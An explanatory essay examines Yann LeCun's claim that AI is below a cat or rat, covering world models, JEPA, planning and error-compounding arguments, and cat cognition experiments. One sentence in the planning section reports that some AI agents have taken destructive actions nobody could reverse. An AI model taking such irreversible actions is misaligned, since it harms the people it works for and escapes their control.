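# Whether AI is below the level of a cat or a rat, and whether animals and machines fit on one ladder of intelligence

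## The house-cat claim and the ladder behind it

The house-cat claim is that current artificial intelligence (AI) is less intelligent than a cat or, in other versions, a rat or a dog. Its best-known proponent is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, when he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company launched its website in January 2026 with the statement "Real intelligence does not start in language," quoted in Quartz. According to The Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026), AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative to the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. LeCun therefore now has a financial stake in the limits of that technology,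 but he was already making the claim at Meta while it was building its own language models.

In July 2026 LeCun told an audience in Paris that no machine could do what a house cat does. The claim sounds odd at the end of the year, because AI has done things no cat will ever do. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and in November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out that had been open since 1859. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of a talk he gave in June, LeCun grants that language models are superhuman at translation and at some coding. But he denies that this kind of skill adds up to the intelligence an animal has.

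### Language models, agents and world models

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a long answer takes thousands of steps. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun describes two forms of training that follow: experts write example answers for the network to learn from, and people rate the network's own answers so that it produces more like the good ones. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, so a human rater is often unnecessary.

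LeCun uses the phrase "pure LLM" only for a network that just produces one token after another. Some newer systems generate many candidate lines of reasoning and use a second network to pick the best, and he no longer counts these as pure language models. This matters for the house-cat claim because a statement about what "LLMs" cannot do may not apply to the products people call LLMs.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. In the usual design, a language model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to propose the next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the model stops without finishing it. Agents do the day-long software tasks. A robot can also be an agent, using motors instead of commands. In the lecture covered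 in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun complained that almost none of these systems can predict the outcomes of their actions.

That prediction is the job of a world model. As LeCun defines it in *Daedalus*, a world model takes the state of the world at time *t* together with an action that the system imagines taking, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1. In symbols, with *s* for the state and *a* for the action:

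*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

A system that has *f* can apply it repeatedly to predict where a series of imagined actions would lead, then search for the series whose predicted end state is closest to its goal. LeCun calls this planning. Suppose a cat looks from the chair to the shelf, stays put, and then goes round by the windowsill. It would be planning if it held back because it predicted that the jump would fail. Whether cats do anything like this is an empirical question. LeCun distinguishes models like *f* from those that only predict what will happen if nobody interferes, such as an astronomer's model of a planet's path.

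Other researchers use the term "world model" differently. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs also builds world models, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, O'Brien (2026) notes that definitions tend to follow the product someone hopes to sell, such as a robot or a video game. The idea has been around in AI research for decades, according to The Daily Observer, which traces the current interest to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The house-cat claim depends on LeCun's version, in which the model's purpose is to predict the effects of one's own actions.

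### From chatbots to robots

LeCun has compared AI with animals many times, but not always with the same machines in mind. An early comparison, from June 2023, was about chatbots and included dogs as well as cats. Business Insider reported it under the headline *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023). According to Citi Newsroom, LeCun said that a system that can pass the American bar exam still cannot load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes, and so AI lacks something big that it needs for "not just human level intelligence, but even dog intelligence". The example shows a gap between the machine and the child. Since dogs cannot load a dishwasher either, it supports the comparison with dogs only if dogs have the ability that the machine is missing.

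In 2024 LeCun compared cats with language models and was more specific about the abilities the models lacked. He said in February that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some degree, and that it does so "much better than the biggest LLMs". Climateer Investing's *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024) preserves the remark, which comes from the *Observer*. In March, in the interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he listed the same four abilities as characteristics of intelligent humans and animals that language models either lack or have only in a primitive form.

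LeCun posted the most famous version of the claim on X in May 2024. A researcher leaving OpenAI had spoken of the need to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that the field would first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something cleverer than a house cat. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* records that he compared this to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. Read literally, the post covers every design anyone had for any AI system, built or not, as well as chatbots. By October, when he spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, he was talking about language models again. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* and TechSpot both relay that interview, including the same list of four abilities and his remark that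 "you can manipulate language and not be smart".

At a summit in Paris in early 2025, LeCun said of the whole field of AI, "We can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence," as quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*.

LeCun's most careful statement is in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Daedalus*. He uses "advanced machine intelligence" there for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, and says that current AI systems do not come close to it, "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". He names no species, refers to AI systems in general, and lists two abilities instead of the earlier four, leaving out memory and reasoning. The sentence commits him to less than his 2024 interviews did, but it is not clearly a concession, because "at least" allows for other shortcomings. In the Brown lecture on April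 1, 2026, he was blunter and mentioned only one of the two abilities, saying that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

Then came the robots. In June 2026, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, LeCun told the BBC that there are no robots nearly as good as a rat at understanding the physical world. The Serbian daily Politika's *Зашто вештачка интелигенција не зна оно што зна свако дете* (2026) reproduces the sentence in translation, with robots as its subject. The Daily Observer's retelling opens differently, with "even the most advanced artificial intelligence systems" ranking under a laboratory rat in one important respect. A claim about robots had turned into a claim about AI within a day or so of publication. (The rat had served before: MIT News lists an undated MSNBC item in which LeCun and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum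 hold that a rat is smarter than Google.)

In July, at the RAISE Summit, also in Paris, LeCun made the house-cat comparison again. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* paraphrases his argument that there are no domestic robots or Level 5 self-driving cars (cars that can drive anywhere with no human ready to take over), and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. As part of the explanation, he said language models are "completely useless, essentially" on signals from video or industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In Seoul on October 12, he made much the same case without the animal comparison. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that he compared self-driving cars with a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

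Between 2024 and the summer of 2026, the emphasis moved from language models to robots, though not cleanly. The 2023 dishwasher example was already about robotics, and in the BBC interview LeCun still denied that language models are a route even to animal-level intelligence, although that is a claim about where the technology leads rather than how good it is today. The two versions depend on different evidence. The claim that a language model reasons and plans worse than a cat is hard to reconcile with the Riemann hypothesis, unless "reasoning" and "planning" are defined to exclude mathematics. But the Riemann hypothesis has no bearing on whether any robot understands its surroundings as well as a rat. Someone could consistently give up the first claim and keep the second, so anyone who quotes "LeCun says AI is dumber than a cat" should say which claim is meant.

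### A line from the mouse to Einstein

All these versions depend on the word "even", as in not human intelligence, not *even* dog intelligence. The word implies that building a dog's mind would be a lesser achievement than building a human one, so a machine without dog intelligence must be further still from human intelligence. That follows only if dogs, people and machines all fit on a ladder, a single order from less to more intelligent.

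The ladder is a very old idea, and it did not originally rank intelligence. Aristotle wrote in the *History of Animals* that nature passes from lifeless things to plants and then to animals by steps so small that the boundaries are hard to place. In the *Generation of Animals* he ranked animals by how finished their young are at birth, with those that bear live young at the top, egg-layers in the middle and those that produce grubs at the bottom. Later writers called the ladder the *scala naturae*, Latin for the ladder of nature, and medieval Christian thinkers extended it upward through the angels to God. Arthur Lovejoy's *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) traces this history. In 1745 the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet printed the ladder as a column of names, with man at the top and the orangutan and the monkey just below. He put the flying squirrel, the bat and the ostrich between four-footed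 beasts and birds to fill the gap.

Bonnet's column measured perfection, a mixture of bodily complexity and nearness to God. In the nineteenth century, the measure became mental ability. Charles Darwin had by then replaced the column with a branching tree, and biologists have objected to the ladder ever since. But George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, drew a new ladder for mental powers in *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883). His chart matched animals to the ages of a growing child and put apes and dogs at the level of a child of fifteen months. LeCun uses the same format when he names a ten-year-old and a house cat together as levels that machines have yet to reach.

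Writers on the risks of AI added machines to the ladder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people imagine intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, because other humans are the only minds they deal with socially. Yudkowsky proposed a much longer line, with the mouse and the chimpanzee far below humans and the village idiot and Einstein very close together. Yudkowsky reasoned that the two men's brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, and differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's.

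The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a version of the diagram in *Superintelligence* (2014) to forecast that AI would not pause at the human level. In a TED talk the next year, he described AI moving along it. AI reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, by which Bostrom meant that it can get around a cluttered space as well as a mouse can. It takes many more years to reach the level of a chimpanzee, and many more after that to reach the village idiot. Moments later, it passes the widely admired physicist Edward Witten.

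LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI threatens humanity is "complete B.S." But he and Bostrom both expect AI to match a rodent first and a physicist last. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also assume in their diagram that the last gap is tiny, while the house-cat claim requires only the order. Even the order fits badly with 2026. Proving the Riemann hypothesis belongs at the far end of the line, next to Witten, and if LeCun is right about robots, AI got there before it could cross a cluttered room as a mouse does. Either he is wrong about robots or AI has not been moving along that line.

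LeCun's own view of human intelligence is a reason to doubt the house-cat comparison. He tells Manyika that human intelligence "is not general at all" but a specialized set of abilities that evolved because they were useful to one species, and that a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which he gives the same reason for disliking the term "artificial general intelligence". A cat's intelligence is presumably a specialized set of abilities too, so calling a system smarter than a house cat requires a rule for ranking two such sets, which the comparison doesn't include.

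That leaves two questions, which the quotations combine. The first is whether the house-cat claim is true, which can't be answered until someone specifies the machine, the animal and the ability. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that no robot finds its way through an unfamiliar building as well as a rat. The second is whether it makes sense to rank animals and machines on one ladder, as words like "below" and "even" imply. A person might accept every comparison LeCun draws and still deny that AI is below a cat, because cats can't do number theory. Someone else might accept the ladder but think LeCun has put machines in the wrong place on it.

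## The argument that AI lacks what a cat has

Testing the house-cat claim requires settling what "below" means and which machine, animal and ability to compare. "Below" has at least five meanings in this debate, and the claim is much easier to establish under some than others.

- AI fails at something cats do. This is true but very weak, since cats fail at sums that a pocket calculator can do.
- AI fails at most of what cats do. This is a serious claim, and plausible for robots, but it depends on how one counts the things cats do.
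- AI scores lower than cats on a common measure. Only this version ranks the two in the ordinary sense, and it is the hardest to support, because the measure has to be fair both to an animal that can't read and to a program that has no paws.
- AI lacks a mechanism that cats have. This would be strong if true, because one missing mechanism could explain many failures, but a machine may do the same job by other means.
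- AI learns more slowly than cats. This is probably true of physical skills, but a slow learner can still end up knowing more.

LeCun's examples, such as the dishwasher, are particular tasks that AI fails at. His technical argument is mostly that AI lacks a mechanism, and his figures about children concern how much experience a system needs to master something new. None of these shows that AI scores lower than a cat on a common measure, which is probably what most people take "dumber than a cat" to mean.

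### Three premises

The 2024 version of the argument has three premises.

1. A cat has a model of the physical world, lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan.
2. Language models lack these abilities, or have them only in a very primitive form.
3. These abilities are what intelligence consists of.

The conclusion is that a language model is less intelligent than a cat. The first premise is a question for animal research. The third premise gets the least defence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun calls the four abilities "essential characteristics" of intelligent beings, but abilities can be essential to intelligence without being all of it, so this doesn't justify ranking intelligence by those four alone.

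The conclusion follows if cats are ahead on all four abilities and nothing else counts. If a language model is ahead on even one, someone has to decide how to weigh that ability against the other three. Reasoning is the obvious candidate, given the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun answers this in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Gamble, an investor whose firm has put money into AMI Labs. He says coding and mathematics are exceptions because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. This preserves the premise that cats are ahead on reasoning, but only by splitting reasoning into two kinds and counting only the kind that cats might have.

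LeCun says less about memory. Most of his technical case concerns the world model and planning, and memory is one of two abilities missing from his shorter list in *Daedalus*. A language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed once training ends, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless a surrounding program saves it. Many agents do save notes and read them back later. Whether a file of notes counts as lasting memory depends partly on how memory is defined.

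### Why predicting text is easier than predicting video

A language model can't know exactly which token comes next, so it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which might contain 100,000. Training raises the probability of whichever token actually followed. No network can output a probability for each possible next frame of a video, because there are too many. Even a small colour picture, 256 pixels square with 256 possible levels each of red, green and blue, can take 256 to the power 196,608 different forms, a number with more than 470,000 digits.

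A network could output a single best guess instead, but the guess is often useless. In the interview with Gamble, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. If the hand lets go, anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction. A network that must fill in every pixel minimizes its average error by producing a faint blur of all the directions, an image that matches none of the real outcomes. On the podcast, he describes a camera panning across a room. A viewer can predict a wall and a light, but not what the painting on the wall looks like or how the carpet is woven.

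LeCun also argues from experience. He says that he and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years training networks to fill in missing or future parts of images and video. The networks were supposed to learn features, internal descriptions that another program could use to recognise objects. These features turned out worse than those the same kind of network learned from labelled pictures. This is good evidence against the methods they tried, but it doesn't prove that pixel prediction can't work. Generative video has also improved. Gamble mentions Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces an interactive world frame by frame while a user moves through it, though how much physics such systems have learned is a separate question.

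### JEPA

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to summarize an input. JEPA predicts this summary instead of the pixels.

Training on video uses three networks. A target encoder turns a whole clip into an embedding. A context encoder does the same for a copy of the clip with a region blanked out, typically the same region through about 16 frames. A predictor then tries to compute the embedding of the whole clip from that of the damaged copy. With *E*′ for the target encoder, *E* for the context encoder and *P* for the predictor, training reduces

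error = distance between *P*(*E*(damaged clip)) and *E*′(whole clip)

Because the target is a summary, the encoders can leave out details that nobody could predict. In LeCun's example, a car drives past trees on a windy day, and the embedding can record that leaves are moving without recording where each leaf is.

The error can also fall to zero without the system learning anything. If both encoders output the same numbers for every clip, the predictor is always right. Researchers call this collapse. An older remedy is to show the system pairs of pictures known to be different and push their embeddings apart. Some newer methods train only the context encoder and the predictor, and keep the target encoder as a near copy of the context encoder.

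To get a world model in LeCun's sense, developers blank out the future part of the clip and also give the predictor an action, such as turning the steering wheel ten degrees. The predictor then serves as the function *f*, with an embedding in place of the full state. Language Log reproduces the abstract of a paper on one such system, V-JEPA 2. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it could then plan movements for robot arms, which picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. This falls far short of what a cat does when it crosses a cluttered worktop, but it shows that LeCun's method can work on a real machine.

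It is still unclear whether JEPA is a better method. In *Are World Models set to transform AI?*, the computer scientist Jean Ponce says it is plausible that predicting summaries is more efficient, but that nobody has clearly demonstrated it. Even if JEPA succeeds completely, that won't show that other methods can't produce a world model.

### Planning as search

The idea that an animal tries out actions on an inner model before taking them is older than AI research. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. In LeCun's version, the system uses *f* to predict the result of imagined actions, and adjusts them until the predicted end state is close to the goal. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun notes that they have used it to plan rocket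 trajectories since the 1960s.

Longer plans need several levels. In LeCun's example, a man in a New York office wants to get to Paris. He has to get to the airport and catch a plane. To get to the airport, he has to stand up from his chair, go down to the street and take a taxi. He can't plan the whole trip as a series of muscle movements, because he doesn't know in advance what the traffic will be like or how long he'll wait for a taxi. LeCun says planning in levels is "absolutely necessary" for complex actions, but that nobody knows how to train a system to learn the right levels. If cats plan complex actions, as he says they do, they have something that even his own designs lack.

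LeCun's objection to language models is that they don't search at all. A model does a fixed amount of computing for each token, so a hard question with a one-word answer gets no more computing than an easy one. This was a fair description of most chatbots in March 2024, but it doesn't fit reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of working before they answer. These models can do more computing on a harder problem by writing more tokens. LeCun told Gamble that this is a "very, very inefficient way" to make a predictor approach reasoning.

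He seems to be right about the inefficiency, but his 2024 statement that language models "certainly can't plan" no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and checked every plan with a separate program. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced, solved 245, while the best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. But in a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 tasks and the best conventional planner solved 34.

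To test whether the models had just seen similar puzzles in training, Corrêa and his colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Gemini still solved 231 tasks. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, which may have helped, but it solved only seven fewer tasks in total across the four domains it never recognised. It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were meaningless, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens. It therefore used more computation on harder problems, which LeCun's argument about fixed computation seems to rule out. The conventional planners typically needed seconds on one processor core, while the language models ran on clusters of graphics chips and used orders of magnitude more energy.

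LeCun can still defend his position against these results, because each task came with a formal description of the available actions and exactly what each would change. The researchers gave *f* to the model and asked it to search. A cat looking up at a shelf gets no such description and must have learned from experience what its legs can do. LeCun told Fridman that a language model, if trained for it, could plan a trip to Paris down to the level that words can describe, but not how to stand up from a chair, which the planning tasks didn't test.

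A coding agent doesn't have to predict what its actions will do, because it can run its program, read the error message and try again. This works well as long as mistakes are easy to undo. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that prediction matters most when mistakes are hard to undo, and some agents have already taken destructive actions that nobody could reverse. A cat on a high shelf also needs to predict how a jump will go, because it can't undo a fall.

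### Errors that add up

LeCun has another argument, which would apply even to a language model that had learned a great deal about the world. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Better training lowers *e*, but the chance of a correct answer still falls as the answer gets longer. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when *e* is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. LeCun still held this view in September 2025, when he told a New York University seminar that such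 models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, but as Miranda points out, it depends on the assumptions that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent of one another, and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption".

Errors can build up faster than his formula predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then told them turn by turn which numbers to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside information. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of one group of open models fell from nearly perfect accuracy to below 50% within 15 turns. The error rate also rose as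 the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier turns, the model became more likely to make new ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested showed some ability to correct errors inserted into its reasoning, including models without special training in reasoning. Tokens also differ in how much depends on them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gathers evidence that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. If 90 tokens in an answer of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk and the others carry none, the chance of a correct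 answer is about 40%, compared with 1 in 23,000 if all 1,000 carry that risk. The chance still decays exponentially if the number of risky tokens grows in proportion to the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it grows more slowly, but they haven't measured it.

Checking can change the result completely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers made each move a separate task and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

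*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

With *p* at 99% and a required lead of four votes, a wrong move is accepted about once in 96 million moves, and the whole puzzle is solved correctly about 99% of the time. Without voting, the same error rate would make success practically impossible. The real system completed more than a million steps without an error.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step. *LEAD* (2026), a study of similar long tasks, found that errors cluster on a few hard steps, and that a step carried out in complete isolation can't correct an earlier mistake. Long tasks therefore remain a weakness, but the cause is not a law that applies to every system that produces one token at a time.

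LeCun's own method has the same difficulty. A planner that applies *f* fifty times feeds each prediction into the next, so small errors can grow. He recommends predicting in less detail further ahead and replanning as results come in. An agent that reads an error message and rewrites its code is also replanning. The formula describes a system that never checks the results of its actions, but cats need to check theirs too.

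### What a child sees and a model reads

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information to teach a system how the world works. His evidence is a calculation about children. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In the version he gave Gamble, each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so the two optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That makes

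16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun says this is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person roughly 400,000 years to read.

In 2024 LeCun put the optic nerves at 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes in the training text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a commentary posted online, cites an estimate nearer 2 megabytes a second and adds that the actual information content is probably orders of magnitude lower. With the lower figure for the eyes and a larger one for the text, the ratio has since fallen to roughly one to one.

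The calculation shows that vision delivers a lot of raw data, and that a model's training text is not so large by comparison, but it doesn't show how much anyone learns from the visual data. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives more than 100 million bytes, nearly all repeating what the first second contained. When Fridman suggested that language is already compressed, LeCun agreed, but replied that repetition helps a system that learns by prediction because it gives the system more structure to find. That may well be right, but it concerns the kind of data rather than the amount. A child born blind receives no visual data and still learns that cups fall and that people want things. LeCun could answer, as he told Fridman, that touch supplies a similar amount of data, but that would mean vision isn't essential.

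The amount of data can't explain why a house cat would understand the physical world better than a language model. A one-year-old cat that is awake ten hours a day has had 3,650 waking hours. Even if its eyes carried as much data as a child's, it would have received about 2.6 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly a quarter of what LeCun now estimates for a language model. The cat may have had better data, since what it sees changes when it moves, or evolution may have prepared its brain for this. Training on video alone doesn't make a model learn as fast as a child. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, more than sixty times the hours a four-year-old has been awake.

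### Looking for world models inside language models

LeCun told Fridman that most of what babies learn about the physical world is "just not present in text". Researchers can test a weaker version of this claim by training a network only on sequences of symbols, then looking inside it for a model of whatever produced them.

In the best-known success, researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that a simple calculation on the network's internal activity recovers the position of every piece with more than 99% accuracy. Researchers can also read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary language model. But *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) also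 reviews failures. A network that had learned the paths of planets did not recover Newton's mechanics, and one that had learned taxi routes through Manhattan seemed to have an incoherent map, even though it predicted the next turn almost perfectly.

In the taxi case, Keyon Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the network's map from its routes in 2024, and the result looked nothing like Manhattan's streets. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same network. They activated the network's internal pattern for one intersection, gave it a move, and measured which other intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. This is very close to LeCun's *f*, with an intersection as the state and a move as the action.

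The network stores its map of 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns. On long, unfamiliar rides, the signal for its current position sometimes grew weak enough for another intersection's pattern to interfere, and the network then chose a turn that didn't exist. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, most of the bad turns became much less likely. An outside observer would have concluded from the bad routes that the network had no map, so it is risky to infer from a failure that a machine or a cat lacks a mechanism.

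Even so, a network can have *f* without planning with it. This one finds its way with a kind of internal compass that favours turns towards the destination, and Beckmann and colleagues report no search through imagined routes. The Manhattan it navigates is also much simpler than a kitchen, with numbered intersections and a few legal turns.

Drożdż and Heilbron's own experiment is closer to ordinary language. They wrote short stories in which characters move objects from place to place, and asked where an object ended up. People had 40 seconds to read each story. They answered correctly between 75% and 80% of the time, and did worse as the stories became more complicated. Two models with about 70 billion parameters got almost everything right at every level of complexity. The models tracked the changing situation well, but the stories described every change in words.

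So networks trained to predict symbols can have models of small worlds made of symbols. This contradicts the claim, which *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to LeCun, that such networks can't have world models in principle. Much of LeCun's case could still be right about physical events, because whether text can teach a network what happens when a glass slides off a wet tray is a separate question.

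### The reply that AI is already at the human level

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, argues that it does. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, all at the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth and depth, meaning ability in many fields and strong performance within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike way of thinking, because people don't require all that of one another.

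They judge AI by tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the kind Alan Turing's imitation game tests. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The four placed the best language models in the first two tiers in February 2026, nine months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

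They answer the objection that language models have no body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a mind must be able to do physical tasks, but a weaker one to LeCun, because Hawking spent his childhood running about and handling things before he fell ill as a young man, and he could see and hear throughout his life. LeCun also doesn't insist on a body. He told Fridman that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated.

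Another of their examples is a stronger objection to the house-cat claim. An octopus can control eight arms independently and a human can't, but nobody concludes that humans are less intelligent than octopuses. The same reasoning suggests that general intelligence doesn't require a cat's special skills either. LeCun would presumably reply that predicting the effects of one's actions is the core of intelligence rather than a special skill. Chen and colleagues reject this, his third premise, because they judge a system by what it can do and not by how it does it. By their standard, a language model can be at the human level and still be unable to do things that a kitten does, which is a contradiction only if reaching the human level requires passing the cat's level first.

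## What cats and rodents have been shown to do

The first premise of LeCun's 2024 argument is that cats model the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Experiments can test this, but psychologists have run few on cats. Vitale Shreve and Udell (2015) reviewed the field in *What's inside your cat's head?* and found much less research on cats than on dogs. By contrast, researchers have watched rats and mice in mazes for about a century, and can now record from hundreds of their brain cells at once.

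### Hidden objects

A cat hunts better if it knows that a mouse still exists after running behind a sofa. Psychologists call this knowledge object permanence, and their tests for it come from Jean Piaget's work on infants. In a visible displacement test, the animal watches someone put food or a toy behind a screen and can then search for it. In an invisible displacement test, the experimenter carries the object behind the screen in a container, leaves it there, and shows the animal the empty container. An animal that goes straight to the screen seems to have worked out a movement it never saw. Human infants develop this ability between 18 and 24 months of age.

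Cats have passed the visible test in many experiments, though they forget quickly. Vitale Shreve and Udell describe a 2006 experiment in which Fiset and Doré made cats wait before searching. The cats' success rate dropped steeply over the first ten seconds and was barely above chance after a minute.

In most experiments cats have failed the invisible test. The main exception is a 1992 experiment by Dumas with 19 cats. Each cat saw a piece of food on a transparent string through a clear part of a screen and walked towards it. While the cat was passing behind an opaque part, the experimenter pulled the food behind a second screen. The cats found it in an average of 8.57 trials out of ten. Dumas argued that this was a fairer test because a hunting cat often has to anticipate where its prey will go. But Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025), in *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using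 violation-of-expectancy*, note the objection that Dumas did not rule out associative learning, since a cat might have learned over several trials where the food tended to turn up.

Forman and colleagues then tested 18 cats in their own homes. In the easy, visible version, the owner or a researcher put the cat's preferred toy into one of two cardboard boxes while the cat watched. Cats can do this, but they found the toy in only 16 of 36 trials, or 44%, partly because in 15 trials the cat never moved towards the boxes. In the 21 trials where the cat made an attempt, it looked into the correct box first 15 times.

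The harder version relied on surprise. Infants and dogs tend to look longer at an event that contradicts their expectations, or to investigate it more. The person hid the toy in one box, held a folder in front of both, and either swapped the boxes or pretended to. The toy then came out of the place where the cat had last seen it or the other one. If cats react as infants do, the second event should have interested them more, but it interested them less. They approached or touched the box that held the toy in 24 of the 36 ordinary trials and in only 11 of the 36 surprising ones. The cats evidently told the two events apart, but the result contradicts the prediction and so can't support it. Nobody knows why the surprising event interested them less.

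### Rattles and voices

Saho Takagi and colleagues at Kyoto University have tested cats through hearing, because cats often locate prey by sound. In *Do cats (Felis catus) predict the presence of an invisible object* (2015), Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues first shook an opaque container in front of 31 cats. The cats looked at it about as long when it gave off white noise as when a wooden block rattled inside, so they may just have liked noise. In a second experiment, with 24 cats, the researchers played the same rattle either in time with the shaking or out of step with it. The cats looked longer when sound and movement matched, and kept doing so after the container was back on the floor and silent.

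The follow-up, *There's no ball without noise* (2016), led to headlines about cats that understand physics. The researchers used an electromagnet to control whether metal balls rattled inside a container and whether they fell out when it was upside down. Each of 30 cats saw all four combinations. A rattle followed by falling balls made physical sense, as did silence followed by nothing falling. On average the cats looked longer at the other two combinations, which did not make sense, and the researchers wrote that this might be evidence of "a rudimentary understanding of gravity".

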